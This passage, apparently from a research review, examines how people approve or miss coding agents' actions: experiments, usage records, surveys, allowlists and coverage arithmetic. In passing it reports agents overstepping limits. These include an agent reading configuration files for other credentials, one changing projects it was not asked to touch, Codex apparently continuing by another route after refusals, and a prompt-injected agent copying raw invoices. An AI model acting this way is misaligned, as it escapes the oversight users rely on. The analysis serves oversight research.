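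Participants often became more permissive. In 56 cases, a person who had said "never" to an example before the task later received a request for the matching overreach action, and in 24 of them the person approved it. The wording may have contributed. The earlier question described the assistant reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", whereas the request just said "Read your private messages", so participants had to notice for themselves that the action was outside the task. The trip may also have made some actions seem more useful, but Yan did not ask people why they changed their minds.

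### Selection, late recruits and short sessions

The 66.8% approval rate in the rules group isn't directly comparable with the other two. People who felt strongly about private data could forbid access to it and then received no requests about it. The remaining requests went to people who were less opposed, so the approval rate could be higher even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

Selection can't account for the whole difference, because a gap remains when all overreach actions are counted, including those the rules decided. Of these actions, 60% went ahead under standing rules and 40% under per-action approval. Even for private data, which ten people had blocked outright, 36 of 70 actions went ahead in the rules group, compared with 24 of 68 under per-action approval.

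It is not clear why approval rates differed between the rules group and the automated review group. When Yan adjusted for what people had said before the task, the gap only narrowed from 20.6 points to 19.5. People who have written rules may feel protected and examine each request less critically, but participants in all three groups reported similarly high control. Yan also did not design the experiment to separate the effect of writing rules from differences in which actions produced a request and when.

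Recruitment is another weakness. The first round assigned people at random but left only 16 usable participants in the rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. In the first round, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruits did not produce the result. But 16 of 94 is a small share if people were assigned evenly, and more people may have dropped out of the version with the extra step. Those who finished it could then differ from the people in the other groups.

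Yan did not test rare harm or long sessions. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, compared with 0.5% in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, and nobody answered more than 18 requests. The experiment suggests that people can approve a lot of overreach before fatigue sets in, but it did not measure how much worse they would become after 200 harmless requests.

### Decisions about personal data

Wu, Yang and colleagues studied narrower decisions in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people online and asked each to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with a particular tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking tool. Participants could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. Each person made 20 decisions, and in five the assistant also asked for data that the tool did not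 need.

On average, people chose "always" for 34% of the questions and "never" for 11%, permanently settling about 45% of them. Yan's participants did so for only 19% of their rules. The studies differ in many ways, but this gap is what one would expect if people commit more readily to a rule that covers one kind of data and one tool than to a rule that covers everything private.

Answers varied widely by subject, with people choosing "always" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Preferences also differed within a subject, so a single rule for "travel" would have suited few people. Among the travel tools, 51% of answers for the weather service were "always", compared with 18% for cloud storage, where the assistant would be fetching passport scans and visa records.

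Wu and colleagues also asked participants which data the assistant needed for each task, then compared their answers with a list of what the tools required.

| Did the tool need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared once or always |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

The third row shows the effect of a mistaken belief, which a better explanation of what the tool needs might correct. The last row is more surprising, because people shared data that they had judged unnecessary. They did this even though the researchers had asked about their privacy concerns at the start and warned them with every question that the assistant might collect too much. People might share more in everyday use, without those reminders. They might also share less, because the data in the experiment was imaginary and so easier to give away.

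Participants also shared too little, withholding their social security number in 46% of cases where the tool needed it. These refusals protect the user but can stop the task, and they would not show up in a study that counted only excessive sharing.

Wu and colleagues used the answers to train a model that predicts a person's next decision with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy here means matching what the person would have chosen, so if that person tends to share too much, an accurate model will reproduce that tendency.

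### What the request shows

Some harmful actions look harmless in the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The user can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

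The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much information came with each request. Twenty volunteers saw each version. The *d'* and cut-off values in the table are calculated from the approval counts.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | *d'* | Cut-off | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
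| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

With more information, people were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but they also became more willing to refuse. If only their ability to tell the requests apart (*d'*) had improved, approvals of harmful requests would have fallen from 55% to about 45%. The rest of the fall, to 24%, came from their lower cut-off for refusing.

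A lower cut-off was useful here because half the requests were harmful. In a session with 995 harmless requests, someone who refused 14% of them would cause about 140 needless interruptions. At 33 seconds per decision, reading the requests would take about nine hours. Participants found the two most detailed versions much more demanding than the short description.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The researchers' own design, in the last row, led to fewer harmful approvals than the full log. But the adjusted difference of 7.9 points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. Their design did not help when the harm depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the new design.

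More information can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies in which groups of 12 people checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could follow the agent's steps, but ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes gave a wrong result. In another task, one person accepted the agent's log of three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

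For the final study, the researchers designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. In these studies, participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable.

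Two other experiments suggest that working with an agent affects what people notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had supposedly taken over, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative website designs but narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen.

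### When to ask

An agent could also ask for confirmation after a group of steps instead of before each one. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to place these checks so that a task takes as little time as possible. For a possible check, their model estimates

expected time = time to confirm + P(no error so far) × time for the rest of the task + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (time to find and correct that error, redo the steps since, and finish the task),

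where the sum covers every step *m* since the last check. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks with the lowest total. Frequent checks cost confirmation time, but a late check means more steps to search and redo. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time, so waiting until the end is risky.

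Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Almost all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. When the error was late, they added 4.5%. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

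The test measured time and preference, not how much harm people caught. The agent could also redo every action it got wrong. A late check is enough to fix a shopping cart, but if an agent has deleted a shared branch, a check three steps later comes too late. Because the model is based only on time, it schedules fewer checks as an agent becomes more accurate, even if a single remaining error could be disastrous. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include factors besides time and require a check before any high-stakes action.

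Better timing may not make people better at judging agents' actions, either. In a preliminary study by the same team, eight people each checked real agents' work on five tasks, and they failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

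### Rare harm in a long stream

In all of these experiments, harmful or mistaken actions were far more common than they probably are in ordinary use. The same is true of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people who checked an agent's programming work.

| Experiment | Decisions or tasks per person | How many involved overreach, harm or an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, per-action approval | 18 requests | 39% |
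| Hossain and colleagues | 12 requests | 50% |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 decisions | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 tasks | 86% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 6 tasks | 67% |

No published experiment appears to have hidden rare harmful requests in a long stream of harmless ones and measured how the miss rate changed as the stream went on. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command comes closest, but measuring fatigue would also require varying the number of requests before the command. There is little research on developers in particular, and Salerno and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

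The evidence on longer use comes from records rather than experiments. Yu and colleagues, for example, found that in the projects where approval of agents' code rose, approval of human-written code fell, so the rise was specific to agents' code.

The missing experiment could give each participant a single harmful request, early for one group and after 400 harmless requests for the other. Yan's participants took eight seconds per request, so 400 requests would last about 53 minutes. About 100 people in each group would be enough for a good chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 60%. The harmful request would have to be for something participants clearly did not want, unlike a call to the airport.

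## Usage records, surveys and interviews

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. The figure comes from real work rather than a short experiment, and Salerno and colleagues cite it as a sign of approval fatigue. But as the example of 1,000 requests showed, careful and careless reviewers can both accept this many requests when harm is rare.

### What an approval rate can establish

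A user who refuses 7% of requests can't have stopped every harmful one if more than 7% were harmful. If *A* is the share approved and *p* is the prevalence, then

lowest possible miss rate = 1 − (1 − *A*)/*p*,

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. The highest possible miss rate is 100% in every row of the table, because all the refusals could have been of harmless requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Lowest possible miss rate if users approve 93% | Lowest possible miss rate if users approve 97% |
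|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 20% | 65% | 85% |

Harmful requests would therefore have to be common for an approval rate of 93% to prove that users miss them, and they probably aren't. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of agent actions through the company's public API appeared to be irreversible. This figure doesn't measure harm, since users want many irreversible actions and some damage can be repaired. Still, it suggests that ordinary use is closer to the top row than the bottom one.

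The average also hides differences between users. If 70% of requests went to people who approve everything and 30% to people who refuse nearly a quarter, the overall approval rate would still be 93%. The rate counts only the requests that people see, so a user who answers "yes, and don't ask again" adds one approval to the total, however many times the agent later runs that command.

Anthropic's later figure of 97% implies less than half the earlier share of refusals. Anthropic doesn't say which period or requests either figure covers, so the two figures can't show a trend. If refusals did fall, users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the users who refused most often may have switched to another mode.

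Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they examine plans more closely. They may also reject more plans because a plan contains more to disagree with. The same level of care could produce both figures. If users objected to 3% of single steps, and the objections were independent, 39% of 16-step plans would contain at least one step they objected to.

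### A dangerous command partway through a session

Three further kinds of data would help to distinguish careful from careless review.

| Data | Expected if users review carefully | Expected if they approve by reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Low, at least for plainly dangerous commands | High |
| Decision time | Longer for complicated or destructive commands | Short, and much the same for every command |
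| Position in the session | Little change in the miss rate | Misses high throughout, or rising as requests accumulate |

Anthropic has not published decision times with either approval rate. In its test with 1,053 paid professional testers, a planted dangerous command appeared partway through each session. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command.

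Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary requests, which is close to the testers' late-session rate for dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people doing different work.

These results are much stronger evidence of careless review than the approval rate is. They also suggest that fatigue within a session is only part of the problem, because testers already missed about 83% of the commands early on. Shorter sessions would have prevented some of the misses, but not most of them.

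However, the difference between the early and late results may not be due to fatigue alone. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was randomized or how many testers were in the late group. With even 100 people in that group, a fall from 17% to 5% would be unlikely to occur by chance. But if the timing depended on how the session went, the testers who reached 50 requests before seeing the command could have been those who approved quickly from the start.

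The setting could also have made people more lenient. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not damage anything they owned. Some may have understood the command and approved it because nobody would lose any data. A developer with a month of unsaved work on the same machine would have more reason to refuse. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than they would be at home.

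Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had a commercial interest in a poor result for human reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resistance to prompt injection. The result for human reviewers also needs independent confirmation. An outside team could repeat the test on developers' own projects and publish every decision, how long it took and when in the session it was made.

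### Automatic approval and interruptions

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. In its usage study, Anthropic measured how often Claude Code users did this and how often they turned off approval requests altogether. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

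One reading is that oversight weakens as people get used to the agent. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a harmful action, and experienced users still don't intervene in 91% of turns. On Anthropic's public interface, people also appeared to be involved in fewer of the actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), although the complex tasks included finding unknown security flaws.

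Anthropic thinks users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirection. The planted-command result gives this view some support, because if approval stops only 14% of plainly dangerous commands, users lose little protection by monitoring the agent instead.

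The switch to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that experience changed only the share of automatic sessions, from 20% to 40%, and that all sessions had the same number of turns. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in manual ones. That gap seems implausible, so something else probably changed as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input however they are supervised. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed, even at the start, from those who stopped after ten.

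The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 of them into groups, and the most common were these:

| Reason for interrupting Claude Code | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
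| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these interruptions steer the work rather than prevent harm. Some corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, and "doing too much" could include overreach, but the categories don't separate those cases, so we can't tell whether monitoring catches more harm than approval did. The most useful figure would be the share of harmful actions that users interrupted in time to prevent damage, reported separately for manual and automatic sessions.

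Independent records show a similar interruption rate. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns by sending a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

That difference suggests that people do much of their supervision after the agent has acted. The logs contain about nine actions for every user message, so if users interrupt 4.5% of turns, they interrupt roughly once per 190 actions. A developer who sees bad code at the end of a turn can ask for a new version, but can't recall a private file that the agent has already sent to a public website.

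The logs show that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote at least 99% of the code they finally saved, and 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better in the first kind of session or the developer may have looked at it less. The approval rate is ambiguous in a similar way. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, who may supervise agents differently from employees working on private code.

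Greater use of automatic approval has caused some harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 105 of 290 incident reports to user review, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Usage records show what people clicked but not what they looked at before clicking. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers directly. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied data-sharing decisions.) They recruited current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Some came through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and others through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6.

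The researchers had to discard most of the responses:

| Stage | Responses left |
|---|---|
| All submissions (492 from posts and referrals, 91 from Prolific) | 583 |
| After removing incomplete, duplicate and ineligible responses, failed attention checks and self-declared bots | 461 |
| After removing responses completed too quickly | 210 |
| After a manual review of 38 suspicious cases | 203 |

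The minimum completion time alone removed 251 responses, all from the social media and referral group. Completion times in that group fell into two clusters, and the team set the minimum at 13 minutes, near the point where a response was equally likely to belong to either cluster. One response removed later included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The final sample included 25% of the submissions from posts and referrals and 87% of those from Prolific. The minimum probably excluded some genuine respondents who answered quickly, and people who hurry through a survey may also hurry through approval requests.

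The survey asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Most (64%) often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and connected services.

The 64% figure counts anyone who reported the habit for at least one of seven action types, so a developer who approves web searches without careful review counts the same as one who approves destructive commands that way. If 21% of developers had reported the habit for each type and their answers were independent, 81% would have reported it at least once. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the habit is concentrated in some developers. The habit may also be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, and Wu and colleagues don't treat it as a mistake.

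Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The odds of this habit were 23% lower for careful code reviewers (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval ran from 59% lower to 42% higher (0.41 to 1.42). Many careful code reviewers therefore approve actions casually, but the survey can't rule out a moderate link between reviewing code carefully and reviewing actions carefully.

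One review practice did go with closer attention to actions. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

- reading passwords and other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or confidential data
- changing production systems or their configuration
- running destructive or privileged commands

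Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a person something concrete to check. A command has no diff until it has run, and by then its effects may be outside the code. But these developers may inspect diffs and read commands because they already pay attention to details, not because diffs make them careful.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The odds were about three times as high, and 2.76 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. Adjusting for use matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve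 more casually.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether reading about incidents came before careless approval or after it. Reading about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, and one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. Cause and effect could run the other way, because someone who approves commands without looking is more likely to have a problem themselves. Developers who know the risks may also rely on watching the agent, as 57% of the whole sample said they did.

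Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This counts somewhat against the idea that oversight has simply shifted to other forms, although using safeguards isn't the same as watching the agent. Only 20% of the whole sample kept or examined logs of agents' actions.

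Developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. As in Anthropic's records, people mostly intervened to get the work right. Some of these interventions also protected users, since changing more than the user asked for is overreach.

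### When people stop reading

To look more closely at approval decisions, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to design a survey that 115 people completed. Eight of those said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 for the questions about requests. Many questions allowed more than one answer.

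| Statement about approval requests | Share of the 107 who chose it |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file is named | 31.8% |
| I look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

In the interviews, people described shortcuts that depended on the situation. They looked harder when an action was unexpected or could change something. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Interviewees were less careful inside a sandbox, with a tool they trusted, or when a request resembled earlier ones. One said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test whether the result ran.

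These shortcuts often make sense, because reading a file is usually less dangerous than deleting one and a sandbox limits the damage. But the shortcuts depend on the reviewer recognising unusual requests. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, an agent read configuration files to look for other credentials after a failed login. A reviewer who skims familiar-looking requests to read files could easily approve one like that.

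Several interviewees also described overreach that no approval request would have revealed. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, apparently using a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals.

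Approvals can be as ambiguous as refusals. Someone who has approved a type of command 20 times in a row may want the agent to run it freely, may have judged each case separately and found it harmless, or may have clicked without reading. The approval record would look the same in all three cases. A system that turned those approvals into a standing permission would do what the first person wants, but it would take future decisions away from the second and give the third a permanent rule based on requests they never read.

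Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Fatigue and deadlines can change a person's answers from day to day. The setting can also change them, since 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A rule learned from a personal project could be much too permissive on a company's production system. A tool could avoid part of this problem by asking whether the user wants a rule and where it should apply, although a tired user may click through that question too.

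### What people report about their own attention

People don't report their own inattention reliably, because someone who approves a request without noticing it has little to remember. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Respondents may have taken "close attention" to mean choosing settings carefully, but the gap suggests that the answer depends on the wording of the question.

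The survey answers look less reliable when compared with the results of the planted-command test. If nearly half of the testers had read every request carefully, and careful reading always exposed a plainly dangerous command, the testers would have caught nearly half of the planted commands instead of 13.6%. The testers and the survey respondents were different people, and the testers had less to lose, but the gap is still too large to estimate the miss rate from survey answers.

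People may also allow agents more access than they say they would. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action approved 40% of overreach requests, including many for private messages and bank records.

Self-selection adds further uncertainty, and it isn't clear which way it biases the results. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid respondents through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media. People with strong views about permissions were probably more likely to take part, and they may read requests more carefully than most. The eight respondents who had never noticed a request answered none of the questions about handling them. They may have been the least attentive, or they may have used automatic approval. Wu and colleagues paid participants, which can attract people with less interest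 in the subject but also attracts fraudulent answers. Neither team claims that its percentages describe developers in general.

Both surveys also leave out the number of requests people receive. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allowlists, so of two respondents who "often" approve without close review, one might see every command the agent runs and the other only the few that no rule covers. The habit would be more worrying in the second case, because those requests are more likely to matter.

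The surveys offer little evidence on whether people review less closely as requests pile up within a session. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful "over time", which could mean over months, as their trust grew. Wu and colleagues asked about a typical month and list declining review over a session as a hypothesis for future studies. They also hypothesize that developers who watch the agent and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. Testing both hypotheses together would require recording each request's position in the session, the time spent on it and whether the user was monitoring the agent, and planting some harmful requests among the ordinary ones.

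## Actions that never reach the reviewer: allowlists and standing permissions

A reviewer can't refuse an action that runs without a request. Choosing "don't ask again" for `npm test` once approves every later test run in the project, and Anthropic's built-in exemptions let other actions run without any request. How much harm approval prevents depends on which actions are exempt as well as on how carefully people review the rest.

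### What runs without a request

In Claude Code, the permission mode sets the starting point. The table summarises the modes described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without a request |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits, and common file commands inside the project |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the automated reviewer approves |
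| Auto | Nearly everything that the automated reviewer doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Users can't always tell from a mode's name which actions it allows without approval. Accept-edits mode also lets the agent move, copy and delete files in the project without asking. In bypass mode, the agent still needs approval for a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory or another critical folder.

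Users can widen or narrow these exemptions with their own rules, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. An allow rule for `git log` lets the agent read a project's history, but a rule for `git` covers every Git command, including the one that deletes branches.

Most people probably create rules by answering permission requests rather than by writing the rules themselves. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer creates a lasting rule for a command, but for a file edit it applies only until the session ends. Claude Code offers the option only when the request can show everything the answer would allow. One answer can still create up to five rules if the agent has joined several commands together. A developer can also store permission settings with the project's code, which gives everyone who works on it the same rules.

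In Anthropic's software for building agents, an allowlist approves certain tools in advance but, despite its name, doesn't forbid the others. The permission mode determines whether the agent can use those. If a programmer lists only the file-reading tool and chooses bypass mode, the agent can still edit files and run commands. In don't-ask mode, the same list would limit what the agent can do.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar range of settings. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of who can authorise what in agent systems, describes three configurations. In one, the user can approve actions. In another, a separate review agent called Guardian assesses the requested action with its own model. In the third, the coding agent acts without either. The limits on what the agent can run also differ, so the same command could pause in one configuration and run in another.

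A developer might write "never delete branches" in the instructions file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. This makes a deletion less likely, but the permission software doesn't enforce it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes such instructions from the enforced layers: permission rules, the sandbox and isolation by the operating system. A user who mistakes an instruction for an enforced rule may believe that an action needs approval when nothing would stop it.

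### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the automated reviewer. Anthropic described three tiers when it introduced the mode:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** A fixed list covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files, search text or navigate code. The user's allow rules also apply here.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can create and change files in the project folder.
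3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, connections to other services, the start of further agents, and changes to files outside the project all go to the automated reviewer.

The second tier exists for speed, since a coding agent edits files constantly and each check takes time. Anthropic also argues that the user can review edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. That is a good argument for source code, provided that someone looks at the changes. It is weaker for a file outside version control, or one that another program reads as soon as it changes.

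The first tier created a problem when Anthropic added auto mode, because many users already had very broad allow rules. For example, someone tired of approving small Python programs may have allowed all of them, but a Python program can do nearly anything the user's account permits, including emptying a database. Under auto mode, the first tier would have allowed every command that matched such a rule, so the automated reviewer would never have received the commands most able to cause damage.

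When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore drops rules that allow unrestricted shell access, any script in a language such as Python, or the run commands of package managers. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic says its list of dangerous rules is bound to be incomplete.

The broad rules still apply in Manual mode. A user who chose Manual mode for closer control but had once allowed all Python programs could therefore have less review of those programs than a user in auto mode.

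Anthropic has changed which actions skip review since it first described the rules. According to its current documentation, some read-only commands can now require automated review, and edits to protected locations, such as the folder with Claude Code's own settings, no longer count as ordinary project edits.

### How an exempt action can do harm

An allow rule matches the form of an operation, and operations of the same form can have different effects. Anthropic warns that rules based on command text are not a security boundary. For example, a rule that allows copying files permits a copy under a new name, which destroys nothing, but it also permits a copy that overwrites the only finished version of a report with an old draft. The two commands look alike, and only someone who knows what is in the file being overwritten would object to the second.

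A command that was harmless when a developer exempted it from review can also become harmful later, even if the command itself hasn't changed. Many test programs empty a database before they start, so that each run begins from the same state. This is fine while the project uses a test copy. If the developer connects the project to the shared database to investigate a fault and forgets to switch back, the next exempt test run could erase colleagues' data.

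Whether reading is safe also depends on context. Text search is on the built-in allowlist because it changes nothing, but a fixed exemption for searching would, on its own, treat the credential search in Anthropic's incident log the same as a search for a misspelled variable. Anthropic says, however, that the credential search would reach the automated reviewer.

Permissions also remain in force after the task that justified them is over. A developer who is building a prototype alone might let the agent upload code without asking. Six months later, the project has four contributors and every upload to the main branch updates a public website. The rule is still in the settings file, and because the agent doesn't ask before uploading, nobody is reminded that the rule exists. Claude Code has a screen that lists every rule and the file it comes from, but users have to think to open it. Exclusions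 in security operations centres can also remain after the reasons for them are gone.

Finally, steps that are harmless one at a time can add up to harm. An agent tidying a project might move old reports into a folder called "temp", which is easy to reverse. An hour later, it empties the folder to free disk space. In accept-edits mode, neither step produces a request. A reviewer who saw only the second step might approve it anyway, because emptying a temporary folder is normal.

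A model that receives an agent's earlier actions can do better than a rule that matches one action. Claude Code's automated reviewer receives those actions with the new one and is instructed to treat a chain of joined commands as a single action. This helps only if the harmful step is not itself exempt from review.

### Coverage and the break-even point

An approval system stops a harmful action only if the action reaches review and the reviewer then refuses it. So

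share of harm stopped = (share of harmful actions that reach review) × (share of those that the reviewer catches).

Let *v*, for coverage, be the share of harmful actions that reach review, and *k* the share of those that the reviewer catches. If *v* is 70% and *k* is 60%, the system stops 42% of harmful actions. The other 58% consists of 30% that ran without a request and 28% that the reviewer approved.

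Coverage here means the share of harmful actions that reach review, not the share of all actions. An allowlist could exempt 90% of actions from review and still leave coverage at 100% if all the exempted actions were harmless.

Exemptions reduce coverage but may raise the share caught, because the reviewer has fewer requests to read. Let *k*₀ be the share that a reviewer catches when every action produces a request, and *k*₁ the share caught with the allowlist in place. Without the allowlist, coverage is complete and the system stops *k*₀. With it, the system stops *v* × *k*₁. The allowlist therefore prevents more harm only if

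*k*₁ > *k*₀ / *v*.

With 70% coverage, the reviewer has to catch a share of the harmful requests they see that is at least 43% higher, in relative terms, to make up for the ones they no longer see. The allowlist in the example, with 42% of all harmful requests caught, would be an improvement if the same reviewer would have caught 30% with no exemptions, and a loss if they would have caught 50%.

The table shows the share that the reviewer must catch to break even.

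| Caught when the reviewer sees everything | Needed at 95% coverage | Needed at 70% coverage | Needed at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 15% | 20% | 28% |
| 40% | 42% | 57% | 80% |
| 60% | 63% | 86% | Impossible |
| 80% | 84% | Impossible | Impossible |

Exemptions add little harm when review is poor, because an inattentive reviewer would have missed most of the harmful actions anyway. The top row is close to the result of Anthropic's test, in which about 14% of testers refused a planted command. Exemptions add much more harm when the reviewer is careful. Once the share of harmful actions caught without exemptions is higher than the coverage, even a perfect reviewer of the remaining requests would catch fewer.

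It is less certain that fewer requests raise the share caught. If fatigue alone explained why refusals in the planted-command test fell from 17% to 5%, and an allowlist kept every session short, coverage could fall to 29% before the allowlist did more harm than good. But refusals may have fallen for other reasons. In Yan's user study, people who received 10 requests refused no more of the overreach than people who received 18. On those figures, any loss of coverage would reduce the total amount of overreach caught.

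Signal detection theory gives a more hopeful answer, at least for an ideal reviewer. In the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the reviewer has a *d'* of 2, and a miss is treated as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With no allowlist, this reviewer catches 62% of the harmful requests and refuses 45 harmless ones. Suppose an allowlist exempts 900 of the 995 harmless actions and, on average, 30% of the harmful ones. Harmful requests then make up 3.6% of those left to review instead of 0.5%, so the reviewer should refuse on weaker evidence, and doing so catches 90% of the harmful requests that remain. That is 63% of all the harmful requests, practically the same as before, but the reviewer sees only about a tenth as many requests and refuses 23 harmless ones instead of 45.

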